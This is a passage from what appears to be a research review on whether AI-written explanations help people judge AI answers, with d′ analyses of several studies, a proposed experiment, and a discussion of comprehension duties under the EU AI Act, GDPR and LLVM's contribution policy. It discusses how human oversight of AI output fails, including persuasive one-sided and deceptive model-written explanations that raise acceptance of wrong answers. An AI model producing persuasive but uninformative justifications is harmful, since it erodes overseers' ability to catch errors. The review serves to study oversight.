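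The comparison groups also differed. Melumad and Yun compared AI summaries with web search, which itself raises people's ratings of their own knowledge, as Fisher and colleagues found. So AI users could feel less knowledgeable than searchers and still overestimate their knowledge more. Suppose searchers expect to get 8 of 10 questions right and get 7, while AI users expect 6 and get 4. The AI users are less confident but overestimate their scores by two questions instead of one. Melumad and Yun's results neither show this nor rule it out, because participants' ratings of their own knowledge and evaluators' ratings of their advice are on different scales.

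People may also have been answering different questions. Answers to "How well could you explain this?" depend on how clear the topic seems, and a fluent summary can make it seem very clear. Answers to "How much did you learn?" probably depend more on how much effort learning took, and reading a summary takes little. Someone could therefore reasonably feel that they now understand zippers but haven't learned much.

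None of this fully explains why people in *Designing Against Deskilling* predicted a score and still underestimated it. Test difficulty may be part of the reason, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests, such as sets of LSAT problems, and underestimate them on easy ones. This is also a reason to compare groups that take the same test instead of asking whether AI users are overconfident in general.

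The evidence supports the narrower claim that an AI-supplied explanation can raise confidence without improving performance. Cohen and colleagues found this for answers to puzzles, and Hong and Roth found a similar result for predictions of a model's behaviour. Aslanov and Felmer's result suggests that getting an explanation from a chatbot can be worse than reading the same words on a page. But these experiments were all small, and the larger ones don't show that AI explanations usually leave people with more false confidence than other ways of learning do.

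### An experiment that would settle the matter

In the simplest version of the experiment, people read an explanation, put it away, and predict how many of ten questions about new cases they will get right. They then answer the questions without help. A group that gets no explanation makes the same prediction and takes the same test.

The illusion that the explanation adds is then

(P₁ − P₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

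where P is the average predicted score, A is the average actual score, 1 is the group with the explanation and 0 is the group without it. Suppose people without the explanation expect 4 and get 3, while people with it expect 8 and get 6. The explanation has raised the actual score by 3 and the expected score by 4, so it has added an illusion of 1 question. It has also taught people a good deal. A study that measured only confidence would miss the learning, and one that measured only test scores would miss the illusion.

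To separate interaction from belief about the source, the experiment needs four groups that receive the same text:

| | Told that a teacher wrote it | Told that an AI system wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it on a page | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Gets it by asking questions in a chat window | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Interaction is responsible if the illusion is larger in both chat groups, and belief about the source is responsible if it is larger in both groups that believe an AI system wrote the text. Besides these four groups and the one without an explanation, a sixth would find the same facts through web search, for comparison with Melumad and Yun. In every group, half the people should rate their understanding before the test and the other half only afterwards, to show how much the timing matters. Researchers should also record how long people spend reading, in case chatbot users simply read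 less.

The experiment would need about 175 people in each group, or about 1,050 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups (0.3 of a standard deviation). That is ten times as many people as Aslanov and Felmer had, but only a tenth of Melumad and Yun's total. If all four groups that received the text had the same illusion, neither chatting nor the AI label would be the cause, and a textbook with the same words would mislead people just as much.

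## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

False confidence does most of its harm when it leads someone to accept a wrong answer. Researchers can test this by mixing right and wrong AI answers and recording which ones people accept. In most such experiments, people accepted more answers when an explanation came with them, often including more wrong ones. But a person can accept more wrong answers and still be no worse at telling them from right ones. Some researchers conclude that explanations persuade people without informing them, though their own figures often support only this milder finding.

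### Acceptance and discrimination

Suppose a reader judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 60 of the right and 40 of the wrong. The AI system then adds a fluent explanation to every answer, and the reader accepts 77 of the right and 59 of the wrong. The reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has hardly changed. They reject far fewer right answers than before, but the explanations look harmful if we measure only overreliance, which has risen by nearly half.

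Psychologists measure discrimination with a number called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right answers the reader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, d′ goes from 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.50 to 0.74 − 0.23 = 0.51.

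The formula assumes that the reader forms an impression of how right each answer looks and accepts those that look right enough. Right answers look better on average, and d′ is the size of that advantage. An explanation that makes all answers look better by the same amount doesn't change d′. At a d′ of 0, the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a reader with no bias toward accepting or rejecting will judge about 69% of them correctly at a d′ of 1, and about 84% at a d′ of 2.

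The effect of accepting more answers depends on how often the AI system is right. If half its answers are wrong, the reader above goes from judging 60% of them correctly to 59%. If only 5% are wrong, the same change in acceptance raises the figure from 60% to 75%, although the reader has become no better at judging any particular answer. Out of 1,000 such answers, the reader accepts about 160 more right ones and about 10 more wrong ones. The benefit outweighs the harm for trivia questions, but possibly not for drug doses, where a single wrong answer can seriously hurt someone.

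### Explanations make people accept more

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, a result that shaped this field. The tasks included LSAT questions, which later experiments have also used.

Language models brought longer and more fluent explanations. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that a false verdict on a news headline changed people's beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation written by a model, although explanations with invalid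 logic were less convincing.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the correct answer is no). A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The d′ values below are calculated from the published percentages.

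| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded better.

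As in the 2021 work, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones, so there is no sign that people got worse at telling them apart. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but they report no such difference for explanations. The safest reading is that explanations made people more likely to accept answers without much changing their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

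Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. In the one about Brazil, for instance, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

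The contradictions came up by chance in three questions, so part of this difference may be due to the questions themselves. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, which is discouraging. This kind of help may also not last, because if models wrote more consistent explanations but still made mistakes, lay readers would lose one of the few clues they notice.

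### Five ways to present an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines how people judge AI answers they can't check for themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates saw mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

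One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued for the answer. A third saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a fourth saw a summary of the trace. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
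|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column is again calculated from the formula. For the full trace, z(0.750) − z(0.540) = 0.674 − 0.100, or about 0.57. For the two-sided explanation, z(0.677) − z(0.469) = 0.459 − (−0.078), or about 0.54. For the answer alone, the difference is 0.264 − 0.105, or about 0.16.

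In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved discrimination. The figures don't support this. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. Their d′ was slightly higher than that of the two-sided group. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right ones by more.

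The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population.

The significance tests also don't support the stronger claim that traces or one-sided explanations made things worse than no explanation, because they only compare each group with the two-sided group. People with two-sided explanations judged more answers correctly than people with no explanation (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people with full traces (p = 0.93). The first two results are weak evidence because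 they are close to the usual 0.05 threshold and there were fifteen comparisons in all.

The experiment was also too small to show that traces help. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a range of about −0.1 to 0.9 for the difference in d′ between the full trace and the answer alone.

The results suggest that the two-sided explanation works differently from the others. People who saw it accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they were slightly better at choosing which ones to accept. The other formats mostly made people more willing to accept answers. That makes the two-sided format attractive when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

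Asking a model to argue against an answer has an obvious weakness, because the model argues against right answers too. DeepSeek R1, for example, correctly found the value of an integral. The reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or might get −1 instead of 1 in a later step. These are general ways to go wrong, and the model hadn't found any mistake. Such objections help a reader only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong.

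People's own knowledge also seems to have mattered. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of judgements they got right.

| Can you solve this problem? | Answer only | One-sided | Full trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
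| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7 | 51.2 | 58.9 | 56.7 |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, perhaps because if they were already right, an argument against their answer could only make them doubt it. Explanations seem to have helped most in the middle row, where readers know enough to follow an argument but not enough to do without one. The one-sided explanation did little for people who couldn't solve the problem. This pattern roughly fits the cost-benefit account of checking, but some of the percentages are based on very few judgements.

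Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after seeing DeepSeek R1's answer, so they can't have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached it. These explanations were about the subject, not the system, yet they gave participants an illusion of understanding how the system worked.

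People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% of judgements were right) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). They also accepted fewer answers, 35.6% compared with 86.7%. Most confusing traces came with wrong answers, so people who distrusted an answer because they couldn't follow its trace were often right, and a tidy summary may remove that signal.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

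The third study by Cohen and colleagues shows the clearest benefit from explanations, and their second gives the clearest warning about them. In both, students saw ten answers from an AI system, six right and four wrong. The researchers counted how often students agreed with the right answers and how often they "recovered" from wrong ones, meaning they rejected the AI's answer and chose the correct one. Someone can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one, so recovery is a harder test than rejection, and these figures can't be converted to d′.

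The third study used LSAT questions and had 80 participants, 20 in each group.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

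People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed more with its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A general increase in acceptance can't explain both results. These people were also more accurate than the AI system, which got 60% of the questions right. Fok and Weld had found that human-AI teams are rarely more accurate than both the person and the AI working alone. The group's advantage in accuracy over the other groups was statistically significant. The paper reports an identical test result for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, which may be a copying error, so the evidence on correction alone is less certain. Even in this group, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

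The second study used missing-picture puzzles like those in the first and had 100 participants, again 20 in each group. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those who read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest recovery rate in the study. Those who saw a model's probability for each of the eight options recovered from 37.5%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and may be due to chance, since the groups were small.

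Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the contrast between words and pictures, which is the natural explanation. The LSAT explanations were probably easier to check because an LSAT question is already an argument in words, whereas a reader of the puzzle explanation has to translate sentences back into shapes.

However, the two sets of explanations also differed in form. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to explain its best choice in three or four lines. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 to say briefly how each of the four options related to the question. If ChatGPT-5 wrongly chose B when the answer was C, the reader could still compare what it said about each, whereas someone reading a puzzle explanation would see only the case for the wrong picture. The successful LSAT explanations were therefore closer to two-sided explanations than one-sided ones.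 The models also differed, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments which of these differences was responsible for the different results.

People can also fail to use a good signal, such as the AI's probabilities for each answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a simple rule would have been right on the puzzles. The rule takes the AI's answer when its top option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities. But the rule works only if the model gives lower probabilities to its answers when they are wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and the probabilities did not help.

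### Explanations alongside evidence, and in place of it

In the experiment with Theta, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did, and they were the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and people clicked for only about a quarter of the answers that came with sources.

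When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Still, nearly two thirds of their answers were wrong, although Kim and colleagues found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. Real systems sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims, and then the links might only make the answer more believable.

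Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with evidence. They gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked them to mark each fact as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. For example, one wrong entry listed Alberta as the location of a Scottish study on protecting the capercaillie, a large grouse. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the fact, and a third saw only an AI-supplied explanation.

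Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group accepted 86.5% of answers overall and had an accuracy of 80.8%. We can use these figures to calculate how often the group accepted correct answers (H) and wrong answers (F). Because 70% of the answers were correct, acceptance is 0.7H + 0.3F and accuracy is 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F). The group therefore accepted about 98% of correct answers and about 60% of wrong ones.

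| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the article, and three times as many as people with passages. But d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups. This suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The d′ estimate is fragile because it depends on z-scores, which change quickly near 100%. If people had accepted 97% of the right answers instead of 98%, d′ would be about 1.6.

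Part of the effect may come from what people believed they were reading. The explanation group read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. People who think an independent checker has approved an answer have a good reason to accept it. The result is therefore a warning about presenting a justification as a check, and it may overstate the harm from explanations that people know are justifications.

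Explanations made no clear difference to accuracy on short facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. A summary takes longer to check, and one part can be wrong even when several others are right.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people who could also check the evidence. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. People could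 either use the verdict or say it needed more research.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But 83% of people in the group without explanations opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. Explanations evidently replaced some of the reading, yet people told right verdicts from wrong ones just as well. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents, so a reader could compare an explanation with its sources. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

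Warren and colleagues attribute these results to people's access to evidence. That is plausible but untested, because every group had the evidence. The task also pushed people towards the AI system. In early trials, participants had read the documents and ignored the explanations, so the researchers added a time limit and stopped asking whether each claim was true.

### Which differences between the studies matter

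Having evidence seems to matter more than having an explanation. Explanations were harmful with the animal articles, where they replaced the source text, and neutral with the fact-checked claims, where they accompanied it. Of these experiments, only the one with Theta varied explanations and sources separately for the same people and questions. Adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% without lowering acceptance of right ones. With sources alone, acceptance of wrong answers was lower still, at 68.2%. The explanation may have answered the question well enough that people saw less need to look further.

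The form of the explanation is the next most likely cause. Explanations that gave readers something to compare the answer with did well in both experiments that tried them. Readers saw an argument against the answer on the exam problems, and comments on every option on the LSAT. Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer did worst at preventing overreliance in the experiments with exam problems, puzzles and animal articles. None of the experiments here tested the two forms on the same questions with large groups, and the LSAT result could be due to the task or the model instead.

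The task matters because it determines what a reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test each sentence of an explanation against the question. Someone who reads that lungs contain less water than skin needs a source to check the claim. The evidence on readers' knowledge is more limited and comes mainly from people's own reports about the exam problems. Most participants in these experiments were also students or members of the public, who may behave quite differently from a doctor or an accountant reading about their own work.

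These experiments are also a poor guide to everyday use because the AI systems were wrong 30% to 50% of the time, and a current leading model is wrong much less often on questions like these. People who encounter only one error in fifty answers will probably accept more and check less. Their d′ might stay the same while they miss nearly every error. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. In several of these studies, the researchers had a model write deliberately false answers or explanations, which may contain different clues from a strong model's unintended mistakes.

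### Separating the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary evidence and explanation independently on the same questions. All participants would judge the same set of answers from a current model, including its natural mistakes. Half would see the source material beside each answer. Within each half, some would see no explanation, some a one-sided one and some a two-sided one. A test beforehand would measure each person's knowledge of the subject, which is more reliable than asking them how much they know.

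One of the two main views is that explanations help when readers can check them. If so, an explanation should raise d′ among people who have the evidence and some knowledge, and hardly at all among the rest. The other view is that explanations mostly produce false understanding. In that case, people in every group should accept more answers, both right and wrong, and d′ should stay flat or fall even when they have the evidence in front of them. A third possibility is that a two-sided explanation raises d′ even for people without the evidence. This would be the most useful result for chatbots, since people often ask them about things they can't otherwise look up.

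Such an experiment needs many judgements from each person. Suppose people accept about 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their true d′ varies from person to person by about 0.4. If everyone judged eight answers, as in the study of exam problems, researchers would need roughly 180 people per group, compared with 25 in that study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in d′. With 40 answers each, about 60 people per group would be enough.

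A realistic error rate is harder to arrange. If the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, a participant has to judge 400 answers to see 20 wrong ones, which is much more work than a typical survey involves. Researchers might do best to run the study in a workplace where people already review AI output all day, and mix known errors in with the real answers.

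## Can a comprehension requirement be met in name only?

In the experiments on wrong answers, nobody had a duty to understand what they accepted. EU law on AI and personal data creates several such duties, and a large software project has written one of its own. A duty to understand only helps if it falls on the right person and someone can tell whether that person has met it. None of these duties requires anyone to take a test, and some require so little proof that an organisation could comply without anybody understanding more than before.

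### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Such a system must be supplied to its user in a way that ensures the people overseeing it "are enabled" to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on its output automatically), override the output and stop the system.

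Article 14 imposes a duty on how the provider, usually the system's developer, designs and supplies the system. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that comes with a clear manual, an accurate list of weaknesses and an override button, but the loan officer never opens the manual. The provider may have fully complied with Article 14 even though nobody at the bank understands the system.

The word "enabled" still places some demand on providers. If ten trained loan officers tried the system and eight misread its scores, the provider would struggle to argue that it had enabled people to interpret them. A comprehension test would therefore be good evidence of compliance, but Article 14 doesn't require one, and it qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate".

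Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and a false match in police work led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit. Where the rule does apply, the two signatures would look the same whether the people signing had checked the match carefully or only glanced at it.

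*Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a particular person understand the system, since someone who can't interpret its scores is hardly competent to oversee it. However, the article doesn't specify how competent these people must be or how a deployer should establish their competence.

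Until July 2026, another rule required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, which the Act defines as skills, knowledge and understanding. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, organisations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. A company could probably comply by running a sensible course, even if some of the staff learned nothing from it.

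The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change on the grounds that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights and human rights groups, objects that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on AI literacy. The old rule was already soft because it required effort, not results. But it referred to a sufficient level of knowledge, so a regulator had a basis for asking what staff knew.

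The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to an officially published European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standard on human oversight may in practice decide what counts as proof. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. To speed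 up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on drafts that get a positive result in public consultation. Comments on those drafts will have to wait for the next version.

The draft standard on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to the listing by DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN's published table of contents includes a section on testing for automation bias. For interpreting output, it lists support for overseers and training material, but no test of whether overseers can interpret the output correctly. Reviewers' competence has its own section only for biometric identification. Unless the section on training material requires a test, a provider might earn the presumption of conformity with well-written material, regardless of what overseers learn from it.

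### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another EU law, protects people affected by automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

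Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. CK then asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce the ruling. They refused, saying that the firm had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain why another company had turned her down.

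The case then went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

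This requirement is stricter than Article 14 in that the explanation must be true of the system as well as easy to follow. A plausible account of a calculation the system didn't perform would fail. It would therefore be risky to try to comply with what Sarkar calls "exoplanations", which a language model writes without access to how it reached its answer.

But CK would have trouble finding out whether an explanation was true. Suppose the firm tells her that she would have passed with €300 more income a month. She can understand this easily, but to check it she would need to know the score of someone with the same data and €300 more. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive enough to check the information, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's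 proposal. If a firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In practice, the authority or court may be the only one able to tell whether the explanation is true.

No one has to check whether CK understood the explanation either. But the Court said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision in order to contest it, so an explanation that gives them nothing to challenge has probably failed to serve its purpose.

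### An open-source project's rule

LLVM is an open-source project that makes tools for turning programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Anyone can propose a change, which the project's maintainers then review. LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool they like, but they must read and review its output before asking anyone else to. As the authors, they are fully accountable for the change and should be able to answer questions about it during the review.

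Reid Kleckner proposed this wording to LLVM contributors to replace the vaguer idea of "owning the contribution", so that nobody would have to say, "I don't know, an LLM did it". He was still answering comments on the draft in January 2026 (Kleckner, 2026, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*), so there has been little time to see whether the rule works.

Unlike the EU rules, this rule gives maintainers a routine occasion to question the person who is supposed to understand. The maintainers also know the subject and have a reason to ask, because a bad change will take up their time. If they think a contribution breaks the rule, they send a standard reply asking for more justification. If the contributor doesn't improve the contribution, a moderator can lock the conversation.

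The rule exists mainly to protect the maintainers' time, and it leaves some room for other kinds of evidence. One of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks mathematically whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. That proof is a good reason to trust the change even if its author barely understands it. LLVM has also made an exception for a bot that uses AI to maintain certain build files.

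| Rule | Whose understanding is at stake | What they should understand | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers | The system's capacities, limits and output | How the provider designed and supplied the system |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers | Enough to be competent | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 4 (amended) | Staff | AI, as far as their work requires | Measures the organisation took |
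| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The person affected | How the system used their data | A true, concise and intelligible explanation |
| LLVM's policy | The contributor | Their own contribution | Answers to reviewers' questions |

### How to comply without understanding

Proof of understanding is useful only if people who don't understand would find it hard to produce. There are at least four ways to satisfy a comprehension requirement with proof that fails this condition.

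**Documents in place of tests.** IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in its published advice on preparing for the AI Act that teams that need to show they have competent overseers point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. The chart shows who is responsible but not what they know. EDRi describes a similar risk with the assessments that some deployers must make of a system's effects on fundamental rights. The amended Act lets them refer to an existing data protection assessment where it covers the same ground, and EDRi fears that some deployers will simply assert that the existing assessment covers everything. IAPP is describing current practice and EDRi is making a prediction, and neither says how common the problem is.

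**Sign-off under time pressure.** In the experiment by Irons and colleagues on facts about threatened animals, people with only an AI-supplied explanation worked almost twice as fast as people with the full article. At those speeds, a person would make about 1,150 correct judgements in an eight-hour day with the explanation and about 630 with the article. If a manager used these figures to set a quota of 1,100, anyone who kept opening the articles would fall far behind. The records would show a named reviewer for every fact, but in the experiment, people with only the explanation missed more than twice as many errors as people with the article.

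No study cited here shows how often organisations set quotas like this. Article 26(2) could help, because "necessary support" can reasonably be read to include enough time. The draft oversight standard also has sections on reaction time and overload.

A reason that conveys no information can still persuade people. In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. Those who gave the empty reason that they needed to make copies succeeded almost as often as those who said they were in a rush. When the request was larger, the empty reason stopped working.

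In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how placebo explanations affect trust in software. Placebo explanations have the form of a reason but contain no information. An example would be "We chose this meal because our algorithm selected it for you." Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got placebo ones. People trusted the prototype about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones.

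With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference between real and empty explanations. It also measured trust, not understanding. Still, it suggests that a deployer shouldn't rely on asking overseers whether they feel well informed, because an empty explanation might also make them feel that way. The photocopier experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people may examine a reason more closely when more is at stake. For example, CK, who had lost a phone contract, didn't accept being told about equal weighting.

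**AI-written text as proof of understanding.** When Kleckner proposed LLVM's rule, one commenter assumed it also barred contributors from forwarding reviewers' questions to a chatbot and posting the replies as their own. The commenter thought doing so was no better than saying "I don't know" and wasted far more of the reviewer's time. The policy discourages the practice and strongly recommends that people write their own descriptions of their changes. But a reviewer who receives a good written answer often can't tell whether the contributor wrote it.

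Suppose half of all contributors understand their code, and that this half answers a reviewer's question well 90% of the time, while the other half does so only 20% of the time. A good answer then raises the chance that a contributor understands their code from 50% to about 82%. If a chatbot lets the second half answer well 90% of the time too, a good answer leaves the chance at 50%. The same problem applies to an overseer's written reasons for approving a decision, or an essay at the end of a training course.

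### Overseers who could see the bias

The most relevant experiment on oversight, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it and decided how much to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which of the two to hire or lend to. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

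About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model, which used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each fact counted for or against an applicant, so people using the generic model could see that it gave men a plus and women a minus for their gender. The researchers also warned them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

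These professionals had much of what Article 14 is supposed to provide. They knew what the model took into account, had been warned about its main flaw and could override it. Yet they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

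Participants did not approve everything without looking. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time, so its influence seems to have been modest.

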